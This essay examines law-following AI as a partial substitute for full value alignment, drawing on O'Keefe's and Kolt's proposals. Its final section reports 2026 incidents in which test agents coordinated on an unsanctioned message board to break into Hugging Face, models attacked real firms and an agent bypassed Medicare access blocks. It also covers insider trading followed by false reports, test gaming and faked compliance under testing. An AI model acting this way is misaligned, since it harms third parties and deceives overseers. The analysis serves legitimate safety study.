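# Law as a partial substitute for giving AI systems complete human values

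## Value loading, task-limited systems and four ways law can act on them

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people intend, or as people ought to want. Much of the early work assumed that a very powerful system would need a faithful copy of human values, since it might sacrifice any value its designers left out. Legal scholars and some AI researchers have proposed the less demanding approach of building AI systems that obey the law and leaving the rest to regulators and courts. Societies already treat companies in roughly this way. A company can trade without anyone inspecting its values, but it must follow statutes and safety rules and pay compensation when it injures someone. Whether the same arrangement can work for AI depends partly on what the systems are for and how many of them act at once.

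### The value-loading problem

Value loading means giving an AI system a representation of human values that the system then acts on. The representation is complete when no important value is missing. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) illustrated the difficulty with a programmer who wants a machine to promote happiness. The machine has a utility function U, which assigns a number to every possible world w. For each available action a, the machine multiplies each world's number by that world's probability given the action, then adds the results. It picks the action with the highest total, the sum of P(w given a) × U(w). The programmer has to define U in code, but no programming language contains "happiness" as a basic term. If the programmer defines it in other human words, such as "enjoyment of the potentialities inherent in our human nature", those words need defining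 too, until the definition ends in mathematical operators and memory addresses.

Timing makes value loading harder, because a simple system may be unable to represent any value that people would recognise, while a superintelligent one may resist attempts to change its motives. In *Superintelligence 20* (2015), a chapter summary for an online reading group, the researcher Katja Grace lists the methods the book considers, including writing the values out by hand, evolving them, training with rewards, and starting with simple goals and replacing them later. Each has its own obstacle. For instance, training with rewards tends to produce a system whose goal is the reward itself, and a system with interim goals has a reason to keep them.

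By contrast, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom Grace quotes, thought ethics was one of the easier problems in AI. He argued that a machine clever enough to manipulate people would have to understand what they consider moral, and that it is hard to see what would then stop engineers from getting it to follow morality. As a minimal standard, he suggested naming some admirable people who are now dead and telling the machine to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. One reader objected that the machine could rewrite the books about those people.

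Evidence from language models has since given Davis considerable support on understanding, but it supports him much less on following. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison of human and machine judgments about negligence. Human jurors care more about how common a precaution is than about its cost and effectiveness, contrary to what most scholars recommend, and the models shared this bias. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites simulations in which leading models chose blackmail and deception while acknowledging that they were breaking policy. Those models could represent the rule well enough but did not act on it, and value loading in the sense used here requires both.

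### Sovereigns, genies and tools

How much of human value a system needs depends on its job. *Superintelligence 15* (Grace, 2014) describes the types of advanced AI that Bostrom's book calls castes. A sovereign acts in the world on its own to pursue objectives that may be very long-range. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. An oracle only answers questions. A tool, in Bostrom's usage, is a system not designed to pursue goals, such as ordinary route-planning software.

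A sovereign with a gap in its values could act on that gap everywhere and indefinitely. *Task-directed AGI*, an entry in Arbital's online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, gives three reasons why a genie seems easier to make safe. A task ends, so the system needs only limited effort and power. The system can ask its user questions along the way. And an adequate description of "cure cancer", one that rules out killing the patients, may be simpler than an adequate description of everything that matters. The entry still describes the gain as a step down from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Here, "task-limited system" means any AI system built for a bounded job, with no general mandate to improve the world. Most AI products fit that description far better than that of a sovereign.

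A task-limited system still needs some human values. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, report that an AI agent got someone into a full gym class by finding out how to cancel other people's reservations. Doing even this small task decently required some understanding of what the person owed to strangers. A genie that reliably interprets commands sensibly needs a fair amount of this understanding, which is why Bostrom thought there was little difference between genies and sovereigns.

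Human supervision can fill part of the gap, but it has drawbacks. Grace notes that people are slow, so closely supervised systems may lose out to more autonomous ones. She also doubts that a preview of the system's plan would help much if the system is wrong about its user's values in ways it cannot identify, because it could not tell which details to bring up. Arbital also raises the problem of moral hazard, since whoever commands a genie faces temptation for as long as the genie works.

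That last worry involves two properties that are easily confused, intent alignment and value alignment. An AI agent is intent-aligned when it reliably does what its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, means it to do. It is value-aligned when it also keeps to moral limits that its principal cannot override. If the gym-goer would have been appalled to learn about the cancelled bookings, the agent failed at intent alignment. If the gym-goer would have been delighted, the agent was intent-aligned, and only value alignment would have protected the other members. O'Keefe and colleagues regard intent alignment as unsolved and insufficient, since principals may be malicious or indifferent to others. Value alignment in this sense does not require complete values. A few firm limits would count, though somebody has to choose them, and law is one possible source.

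### How limited systems add up

So far the argument has concerned one system and one user. Even if every system is task-limited and does its job acceptably, the systems as a whole may not be limited.

One reason concerns capability. In his 2019 Comprehensive AI Services model, Eric Drexler argues that superintelligent abilities are more likely to come from many coordinated services, each with a bounded task, than from a single agent. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) build on that model in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any task humans can routinely perform, and argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of them general, that pass work to whichever agent has the right skill or tool. In their example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One finds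 the company filings, a second extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a fourth hands out the work and assembles the result.

They base the prediction partly on gaps in what single models can do and partly on cost. Single models have become much more capable since the prediction was made, so the argument from gaps is now weaker. The cost argument holds up better, because a firm still has no reason to pay for the best model when a cheap specialist will do. The prediction remains a hypothesis. Regulators should worry that the patchwork might form with no central coordinator and no clear moment of arrival, so that nobody would have decided to build the general system or tested it.

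In the main story of his 2021 essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, AI researcher Andrew Critch describes companies handing management over to AI systems because automated firms outcompete the others. The automated firms come to trade mostly among themselves, and their production drifts away from human needs until it exhausts resources people cannot live without. No one has to intend this, and the process does not depend on any particular firm, because competitors take over the work of any firm that slows down. The scenario does not establish how likely such an outcome is, but it describes a risk that inspecting agents one at a time would miss.

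Pierucci and colleagues similarly argue that, with smaller systems that already exist, a developer can audit every agent separately, find nothing wrong, and still release a harmful combination. They cite market experiments in which language-model agents divided up commodities or competed less without being told to collude. Each agent pursued the goal its designers had assigned, and the bad result came from their interaction.

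We call harm of this sort aggregate harm. Many systems produce it together, though no single system's action would have caused it alone or looked wrongful. It does not require a patchwork AGI, and the agents need not be clever or communicate with each other.

### Four ways for law to act

Law can reach AI systems at several points, and the differences matter a good deal for aggregate harm.

Developers can build rules into the system itself, so that it declines to perform certain acts. The most ambitious version is law-following AI, an agent designed to refuse illegal orders and to refuse to use illegal means to lawful ends. Law can also require the organisation that builds a system (the developer) and the one that puts it to use (the deployer) to test it, keep records, or have a person approve certain decisions. Liability applies after harm, when a court makes someone pay, and the prospect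 of paying is supposed to make others more careful. A system-level rule limits the state of a whole market or network rather than the conduct of one participant, as a cap on the total catch in a fishery does.

The deterrent effect of liability is easy to overestimate. Most developers and deployers will carry insurance, and O'Keefe and colleagues note that liability then improves safety only if insurers can price the risk accurately or reduce it. In cybersecurity, arguably the closest precedent, insurance does not seem to have improved security practices much.

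Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of defence. The first is market design, in which agents would trade in an environment separated from the open internet and from real financial systems, and a person would check transactions before they took effect outside it. The other layers are safety requirements for each agent, monitoring, and regulation. They acknowledge that the layers give robust protection if their failures are largely uncorrelated. This is a big assumption, as a small example shows.

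### A thousand purchasing agents

In an invented example with round numbers, a region has 1,000 clinics, each of which uses an AI agent to buy medicines. Every clinic uses 10 packs of one antibiotic a week, one per patient, and keeps 20 in stock. Wholesalers hold another 30,000 packs. A news report then warns that the only factory making the antibiotic may close for repairs. Each agent raises its clinic's target from two weeks' stock to eight and orders 60 extra packs, which is legal and, from the clinic's point of view, sensible. The orders total 60,000 packs, so the wholesalers run out after filling the first 500 orders.

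The factory closes the next day for four weeks. The region started with 50,000 packs, enough for five weeks, so an even division would have lasted every clinic through the closure. But half the clinics run out after two weeks and go without for two more. Those 500 clinics each treat 10 patients a week, so 10,000 patients go untreated. When the factory reopens, the other clinics still have 20,000 packs.

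No single agent had much effect, because 60 packs were only 0.2% of the wholesalers' stock. If one of the first 500 agents had held back, the next agent in the queue would have bought those 60 packs. The clinic whose agent held back would then have run out instead of the next agent's clinic, and 10,000 patients would still have gone untreated.

Rules built into the agents have no effect here unless a law already forbids the purchase. If the law set a definite limit, 1,000 agents could all comply within minutes, which is more than one could expect of 1,000 human buyers. But suppose the statute prohibits only "excessive" stockpiling, and the only factory may be about to close. An agent that cannot see the other orders has little basis for judging whether eight weeks' supply is excessive.

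Duties on developers do better when a single company built all the agents, because a test that ran 1,000 copies against the same news report would have revealed the empty warehouses in advance. If 40 companies had supplied 25 agents each, any one company's agents would have bought only 1,500 extra packs, or 5% of the wholesale stock, and every company would have passed its own test. Requiring clinics to have a person approve large orders would not change much either, because that person would see only one prudent order.

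An untreated patient would struggle to hold anyone liable. No clinic broke a rule, and no single clinic could have reduced the shortage by holding back. A court could perhaps hold the wholesalers responsible if they already had a duty to ration.

These three approaches all fail here because each examines the conduct of one participant, and that conduct was fine. A system-level rule avoids this problem. Suppose a regulator caps extra purchases at 30 packs per clinic as soon as a supply warning appears. Every clinic then has 50 packs, enough to get through the four weeks with 10 left over. The wholesalers can enforce the cap even against an agent that ignores the law.

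The agents might have managed without the cap if all of them had had complete values and known the total stock, because each could then have worked out that its fair share was 30. A single agent with excellent values but no information about the others would mostly have shifted the shortage onto its own patients. The clinics lacked coordination at least as much as concern for others, and the cap supplies that coordination.

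The cap is limited by three general weaknesses of law. First, law is incomplete, so it does not settle in advance what is required in every situation. A cap written for antibiotics would not stop the agents from stockpiling saline. Second, lawmaking is slow. The agents emptied the warehouses in a day, and a cap that took six weeks to adopt would come into force after the factory had reopened. Third, jurisdiction is limited. If half of the 30,000 packs were in a warehouse across a border, where the cap has no force, and foreign buyers took them, the first 500 clinics would take all 15,000 remaining packs under the cap of 30. The other 500 would run out after two weeks, and 10,000 patients would go untreated, as many as in the original shortage with no cap. Even if the regulator noticed in time and halved the cap to 15, every clinic would run out half a week early, and 5,000 patients would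 go untreated.

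## The proposal to build AI agents that follow the law

The purchasing agents in the clinic example broke no law, but Cullen O'Keefe, who directs research at the Institute for Law & AI, was worried about agents that would. In 2022 he published a series of posts about them on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. One post argues that intent alignment combined with superintelligence produces lawless AI by default, because an intent-aligned agent will break the law for any principal who wants it broken. Another argues that contracts, treaties and similar agreements are worth less when each side's agents will violate them on request.

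*Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, set out the full proposal in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. It recommends that developers design agents to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, and that the law require such agents in at least some settings, starting with government.

Earlier legal scholars mostly doubted that a computer could obey the law, because they assumed programmers would have to translate statutes into code. A programmer can do that for a speed limit, but hardly for "reasonable care". Language models remove the need for this translation because they can read a statute as written. When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, there was good but not overwhelming evidence that models could also reason about what they read. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but models recalled the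 rules correctly only 59.2% of the time.

Results have improved since. In their account of a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025, O'Keefe and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in the spring of 2025. Knowledge of the law is probably no longer the main obstacle. But a model that can recognise fraud well enough to earn top marks in criminal law might still commit it.

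### Henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues compare the law-following agent with an equally loyal agent that they call an AI henchman. A henchman treats the law purely as a source of risk. It obeys when breaking the law would harm its principal's interests more than help them, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. It can therefore look completely law-abiding wherever someone is likely to notice a violation.

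An AI henchman would have some advantages over a human accomplice. It would not testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence, and its principal could erase its memory. Most customers would presumably be horrified if their agent seriously hurt someone on their behalf, but a fair number might not mind if it broke the law in minor ways. Each legal constraint also removes options that a customer might have wanted, so developers who sell only law-following agents risk losing business to developers who sell less constrained ones. This is a reason to legally require agents to follow the law instead of waiting for customers to demand it.

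The case for requiring AI agents to follow the law is clearest in government. In one of the article's two fictional scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is behind in her re-election campaign secretly orders a team of military cyber agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A soldier given that order would have had a duty to disobey it, and personal reasons to do so, such as conscience and fear of prison. An agent that is merely intent-aligned has no such reasons. Punishing a government afterwards is also difficult, because officials often enjoy immunity from lawsuits and a president can pardon people who commit crimes for her. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require officials to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it in such a role.

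They are much less sure about other settings. They sketch several possible duties, from reasonable care for developers to strict liability for anyone who deploys an agent that does not follow the law. They also mention technical barriers that would keep such agents off large-scale computing infrastructure. They do not ask for perfect obedience to every law, which few people want even from human drivers. An agent might sometimes take an action it judges possibly illegal, and they care much more about the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law than about niche regulations.

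### Duties without rights

The idea of an agent that obeys the law has a problem, because the law currently places duties on the people and companies behind AI agents but not on the agents themselves. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe a simple solution, which is for developers to build a system to behave as the law would require if the system were a person.

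O'Keefe and colleagues would go further and give AI agents actual legal duties. They propose that the law treat these agents as "legal actors", meaning entities to which it attributes actions and on which it imposes duties. A legal actor need not have rights, much as small children already have rights but few duties. Some critics object that an agent is only a tool. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that nobody should blame a knife for a stabbing, but that if a knife could perceive an impending murder and retract its own blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

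Many offences also require a mental state such as intent, and philosophers dispute whether software can have one. Courts cannot observe human intent directly either, so they infer it from what people said and did. For an agent, a court could consider its instructions, its training and the reasoning it wrote before acting. A simple rule might treat the agent as knowing any information entered into it. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that the written reasoning may not accurately reflect how the model reached its decision.

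The as-if approach would produce most of the same behaviour without changing the law. Legal actorship matters more for the liability of the people behind the agent. For example, the doctrine that makes employers answer for their employees applies only if the employee committed a tort, which is a civil wrong such as negligence. A court could not apply that doctrine to an AI agent's principal unless it could first find that the agent had committed a tort.

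This status might have to include more rights than its inventors hoped. Several people at the Cambridge workshop doubted that a court could fairly decide whether an agent had breached a duty unless the agent had some rights, such as legal counsel and an appeal. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is probably correct, though they still expect agents to need far fewer rights than most legal persons have.

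### Why law rather than values

Developers can also restrain a loyal agent by building in moral limits of their own choosing, but the public can react badly. Google had tried to make the pictures from its Gemini image generator more diverse, and in early 2024 the system drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse and refused to draw a white couple while drawing couples of other races. Critics saw this as evidence that the staff of a few companies were pushing their politics on everybody else.

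O'Keefe and colleagues argue that law has four advantages over values that come from developers. Democratically enacted law is more legitimate, since elected bodies passed it and independent courts can review it. It has agreed sources, because lawyers who otherwise disagree accept that constitutions, statutes and court decisions count. Legal rules tend to be clearer than moral maxims. Unlike ethics, law also has courts that can settle disagreements about what a rule means.

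Clarity is the weakest of these. Basic tort law is on the proposal's list of the laws that matter most, and much of it depends on what a reasonable person would do. Scholars have not agreed on what "reasonable" should mean for a machine. One suggestion raised at the workshop was that an AI system acts unreasonably if it causes injury more often than all the actors, human and artificial, who engage in the same kind of conduct. A regulator could measure that over a year, but it would give an agent little guidance in the middle of a task.

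The ability to settle disputes is valuable, but a court rules months or years after the agent has had to decide, so the ruling mainly helps later agents. With software, it could in principle help every copy at once if developers can reliably update their systems whenever the law changes. Kolt and colleagues list such updating as a separate technical challenge.

Legitimacy is the law's strongest advantage over value alignment, because better engineering cannot supply it. But that legitimacy depends on the state, and an agent that follows a dictatorship's laws is obeying the dictator. Some researchers have started collecting principles for AI systems from members of the public in deliberative exercises. If those exercises became large and binding, value alignment could gain some legitimacy too. So far they are small additions to documents that companies write.

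### A floor with some holes in it

O'Keefe also co-wrote the survey by Kolt and colleagues, which makes a more modest claim. They call the research field that draws on legal rules, methods of interpretation and legal structures to design AI systems "legal alignment", and describe legal alignment as a "lower bound" on safe and ethical behaviour. Law does not address many important moral questions and encodes only a small part of what a community values, so obeying it is necessary but not sufficient. For example, an agent could lawfully talk a lonely pensioner into a subscription she does not need.

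By contrast, a footnote in the *Fordham* article suggests that law-following constraints would solve most of the problems that value alignment aims to solve. But O'Keefe and colleagues also deny that law should be the only constraint beyond intent alignment, so the two sides disagree mainly about how much remains to be solved once an agent obeys the law.

Even "lower bound" may be too strong a term, because a lower bound should hold everywhere and Kolt and colleagues accept that obedience is sometimes wrong. They write that a robustly aligned system would not comply with laws that support genocide, and that some lawbreaking, such as certain acts of civil disobedience, can be desirable. Somebody then has to decide which laws an agent may disregard, and an agent that chooses among laws would undermine the equal application that makes law attractive. Kolt and colleagues mention international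 human rights law as a possible standard. That standard is itself law, but developers would still have to decide when a treaty overrides a national statute.

The survey also describes uses of law that would help even if nobody could agree on which laws an agent should obey. Kolt and colleagues draw here partly on work by the legal scholar Jack Boeglin (2026). People have long had to give agents authority without being able to foresee every situation, and AI developers now face the same problem. Agency law limits what an agent may do in its principal's name, sometimes requires the agent to check with the principal, and sets out when it may delegate work to a sub-agent. A shopping assistant built on these rules would check with its user before making an unusually large purchase, even if the purchase was legal.

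### What a designer has to decide

Before a developer can build an agent that follows the law, someone has to decide which laws it should follow. This includes deciding which country's law applies when the developer, the server and the affected person are in three different countries, and which areas of law the agent needs to cover. Kolt and colleagues give two examples: a coding agent that builds a website must follow copyright law, and a diagnostic system must follow the rules on informed consent and discrimination. A general-purpose agent might need to cover nearly every area, and each added area gives it more chances to refuse a harmless request by mistake.

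The method of interpretation can matter just as much. A textualist reads a statute according to the plain meaning of its words, and a purposivist reads it according to what it was meant to achieve. Suppose that after the antibiotic shortage in the earlier example, the region passes a law that no clinic may hold more than four weeks' stock. Each clinic has 20 packs, so its agent may order 20 more. A textualist agent might reason that the clinic does not "hold" packs left in the wholesaler's warehouse, and reserve another 40 there. Each clinic would then claim 60 packs from the wholesaler, as many as in the original panic, and half the clinics would run out again. A purposivist agent would not make the reservation, because it would defeat the purpose of the limit. But purposivism gives an agent more discretion, and two purposivist agents may disagree about the purpose of the same law.

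Designers also have to choose whether to aim for a probability of compliance or a formal guarantee. An agent that takes 20,000 legally relevant actions a day and complies 99.9% of the time still breaks the law 20 times a day. A formal guarantee would avoid this, but a developer can prove that software obeys a rule only after stating the rule formally. That brings back the translation into code that language models were supposed to make unnecessary. Guarantees therefore seem realistic for spending limits and access controls but not for negligence.

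### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written down

Companies have already made some of these decisions. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company intends its models to behave. The February 2025 version, which O'Keefe and colleagues quote, requires models to "comply with applicable laws". This rule covers both illegal content and illegal actions the model would take directly. The Model Spec also ranks its rules in what OpenAI calls a chain of command, though Kolt and colleagues think hard questions remain about which rule should take priority when two conflict.

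Anthropic's approach has changed more. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in 2023, Anthropic told the model to prefer responses with the least connection to illegal, fraudulent or manipulative activity. It also borrowed principles from legal and quasi-legal texts, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Kolt and colleagues note that the revised constitution of 2026 no longer incorporates such texts. The revision is longer and is meant to give more guidance on what to do when values conflict, which was a weakness of the first version. Kolt and colleagues still count it among the documents that incorporate legal principles, but they cite OpenAI's document for an explicit requirement to comply with the law.

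Both documents are company policy, and either company can rewrite its own. A rule to "comply with applicable laws" gains some legitimacy from the law, but the company still decides how to train for the rule and what to do when it conflicts with another. Outsiders cannot see much of this. Kolt and colleagues criticize companies for not publishing details of the role of law in their systems' design, and conclude that current systems are not generally designed to comply with it. Whether models obey the law in practice has to be tested separately, by experiment.

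### The spirit of the law

Reserving 40 packs complied with the letter of the stock limit but defeated its purpose. To respect the purpose as well, an agent has to understand why people wanted the limit, who would suffer without it and how much that matters. Critics can fairly object that this is still value alignment.

Kolt and colleagues reply that legal systems have their own ways of upholding the spirit of a rule. For instance, codes of conduct forbid lawyers from making frivolous claims, and courts reject absurd readings of statutes. A developer could train an agent to respect similar meta-rules without giving it a theory of the good. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that an agent will at least have to reason descriptively about ethics to understand what the law means. It must be able to work out what a community values, without having to share those values.

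This answers about half of the objection. Working out what a legislature wanted is a narrower task than working out what is right, and language models are fairly good at it. But respecting the spirit of the law, like value loading, also requires the system to act on what it understands. Kolt and colleagues suggest that agents may need something like what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, which means accepting the law as a standard for one's own conduct and not merely as a list of penalties to avoid. An agent with that attitude holds at least one value firmly. The proposal therefore reduces the amount of value loading needed, perhaps by a great deal, but does not eliminate it.

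### Obedience for show

A developer may also fail to instil even that one value without finding out. A henchman obeys the law whenever detection is likely, and detection is most likely during a safety test. If a model can recognise that someone is testing it, as some models already can, a henchman could get the same test results as a law-following agent.

Testing may even make the problem worse. Kolt and colleagues warn that developers who train for a good score on a legal benchmark might inadvertently teach a system to break the law in ways the benchmark cannot detect. They call the result deceptive legal alignment. They propose that testers attack the system in situations the benchmark leaves out. This should help with violations that testers can imagine. For those they can't, O'Keefe and colleagues look to interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models and might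 one day show whether a model foresaw or favoured an illegal outcome.

An AI system can fake good values just as well as it can fake respect for the law, so the risk of faked obedience is not a reason to prefer value alignment. It is a reason to doubt that law offers a way around the alignment problem, and O'Keefe and colleagues do not claim that it does. They write that current training methods give no strong guarantee that an agent will obey any set of constraints, including legal ones. However, outsiders can check legal compliance more easily than good values, at least for overt violations. For example, an auditor can object to an agent transferring money that does not belong to its principal without relying on a moral theory.

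### Agents that change the law

A law-following agent would refuse to bribe a legislator but would have no reason to refuse to lobby one, since lobbying is legal in most democracies. If a rule interfered with its task, the agent could draft an amendment, write to every member of the relevant committee and file thousands of pages of comments with the regulator. If these efforts got the rule removed, the agent could then do what the rule had prohibited without breaking the law.

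AI systems are starting to help draft and interpret legislation. Kolt and colleagues treat the possibility that these systems could shape the law that governs them as a serious problem. Companies have long done something similar through regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control over the body that is supposed to regulate it. Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting the role of AI systems in lawmaking and leaving consequential legal decisions to humans.

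The remedy would probably help with judges and parliamentary drafters, whose work a state can control. It would help less with lobbying, because a human legislator who votes after reading 500 excellent letters from agents has still made the decision. The agents' principals could also lobby against any legal limit on lobbying by agents. An agent with fuller values might decline to campaign for a rule that it expected to harm the public, which following the law alone would not require. Its principal could then hire a human lobbyist with fewer scruples, which would reduce the advantage of fuller values.

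### Whether developers could hide behind their agents

A recurring complaint at the Cambridge workshop was that legal actorship might draw attention away from developers. If the law treats the agent as having committed the fraud, the company that built the agent may find it easier to deny committing it. An actor without rights presumably owns nothing, so it cannot pay damages, and the victim gains little from a judgment against it.

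O'Keefe and colleagues reply that the status is meant to do the opposite. They argue that a company that releases an agent has put a new kind of actor into the world, and that the law should describe the company's activity in those terms and hold the company responsible for the result. They add that their proposal need not change the existing rules on liability for harm from AI agents. Kolt and colleagues also insist that a compliant design does not absolve a developer or a user.

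This reply is convincing in principle, but courts and legislatures could apply the idea badly. O'Keefe and colleagues describe another scholar's proposal under which the law would judge both the agent and its developer, and would require less care from the developer the more reasonably the agent had behaved. This makes some sense, because a well-behaved agent is evidence of careful work. But it would also give a company a reason to defend itself at trial by praising its agent's conduct. A legislature that adopted legal actorship could avoid most of this problem by stating in the same statute that the agent's duties are in addition to the developer's.

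### Many compliant agents

For simplicity, O'Keefe and colleagues assume that one human principal instructs one agent, though they acknowledge that more complicated arrangements may be more likely. Both of their scenarios involve flagrant crimes. Among other benefits, they expect that the state could spend less on policing and intrude less on people's privacy if it could trust agents to follow the law. This is plausible for extortion and murder. The state may need to watch more closely for aggregate harm, because the warehouses in the clinic example were empty even though every agent deserved that trust.

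Kolt and colleagues discuss harms from many systems at once, such as pricing systems that collude and trading systems that bring down a market. They argue that agents that obeyed antitrust law would not fix prices, and that this could work better than human officials bringing one case after another. They add the condition that the law must target the conduct in question. The argument depends heavily on this condition, because many systems may together cause harm without any conduct that the law targets.

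They also suggest that laws written for people could limit the speed and scale of what agents do. Suppose the law had required a pharmacist to sign every large order of antibiotics. The pharmacists would have approved the orders. But if the signatures had taken a week, wholesalers and regulators would have had time to notice that the orders came to twice the wholesale stock, although such a delay helps only if someone is tracking the total.

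Elsewhere in the survey, Kolt and colleagues concede that existing law may be inadequate for actions that are harmless when people take them but harmful at the speed or scale of AI systems, and they think legislators may have to amend it. Some people at the workshop preferred that the agent owe duties to a broad set of stakeholders, possibly including the general public. A purchasing agent with such duties would have had a reason to leave some antibiotics for other clinics, but it would still have had to guess how many to leave.

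## The 2026 agent intrusions and tests of obedience to law

An early experiment suggested that knowledge of the law might not be enough to make a model obey it. In *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 trade shares for a simulated firm in financial difficulty. A colleague gave the model a tip about an unannounced merger. GPT-4 had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, but it traded on the tip in about three quarters of the runs. When it reported the trade to its manager, it usually gave a false reason. Instructions against illegal conduct reduced the insider trading but did not eliminate it.

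The firm was imaginary, and the researchers had designed the scenario to put the model under pressure. In the summer of 2026, much more capable agents broke into the computers of real organisations.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws, and had meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another. OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents got around both restrictions and searched for anything that might help them pass. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private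 code repositories. They also obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data.

OpenAI allowed three outside researchers to examine the agents' transcripts. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on a message board they had found the agents had set up without permission. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public product, with its filters against cyberattacks switched off for the test.

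The transcripts contradict Fortune's (2026) report in July that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. One agent wrote that the user had authorised only the target server and not Hugging Face. Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

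The investigators checked only 10 to 30 transcripts on that point, and GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reading. Since Sol was one of the models under investigation, they could not rule out that it had misled them. But OpenAI published similar passages from its own review, including one in which an agent called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and continued it.

Many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, so agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. They believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify them for this, and most of those who joined the attack hoped to learn how the grader worked. In fact, OpenAI's grader did not check the method, so the agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and passed.

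Over 90% of the agents active on the message board while the attack was growing joined it. A few agents refused, and one of them described the attack as "clearly unethical". Some of the others still had scruples about particular actions. One asked the board for permission to send a dataset's owner a polite email from a compromised account. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea, but the break-in continued. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

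In one exchange, an agent had stopped because it thought it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. A second agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent resumed, writing that authorisation had arrived. Only Hugging Face could have authorised access to its servers. A law-following AI therefore has to know who is entitled to give permission, and that another agent with the same problem cannot give it.

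### Agents that took real targets for fictional ones

After OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar incidents. It reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The models were supposed to break into fictional companies and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor had left the connection open.

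The three models involved responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, extracted credentials and gained access to a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real, but this did not make it stop in any of them. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

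Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The model had written early on that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it realized that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

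Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. This is fair for much of what happened, since Anthropic had given the models false information in their instructions. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising the truth. The newest model behaved best, but three incidents, each with a different task, cannot establish a trend, as Anthropic acknowledges.

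### The Medicare portal

All of these agents were doing security tests, in which the task is to break into computers. An Australian case from 18 June did not involve a security test. The AI Incident Database's entry on *Services Australia* lists a report that an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines when the country's Medicare statistics service repeatedly blocked its access. The agent reportedly bypassed the blocks and entered areas that were not public.

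There is much less public evidence about this case than about the others. If the report is accurate, though, this case may be the most relevant to ordinary use. Looking up spending figures is a very narrow task, and a person who was blocked several times in a row would normally conclude that the owner wanted visitors to stay out.

### How often agents exceed their authority

The incidents show that agents sometimes break rules they can state, but measuring how often they do so requires tests. Exams and benchmarks such as LegalBench measure legal knowledge, so they can't provide this rate. A test of compliance has to give an agent tasks and count its violations.

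The tests that come closest to measuring obedience to law so far concern computer security, where the tester sets limits and records whether the agent keeps to them. This method works fairly well for computer misuse law, because the central offence is access without authorisation, and the tester measures roughly whether the agent stays within its authorisation. It would reveal little about whether an agent obeys consumer law or keeps medical records confidential.

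The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run several such tests. Axios reported in *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) that every model AISI tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations. By AISI's definition, a model cheats if it pursues its goal by doing something that the instructions forbid or that falls outside the limits of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When questioned afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. This is worse than the Hugging Face transcripts would suggest, although a model may be less candid when questioned than in its reasoning while working.

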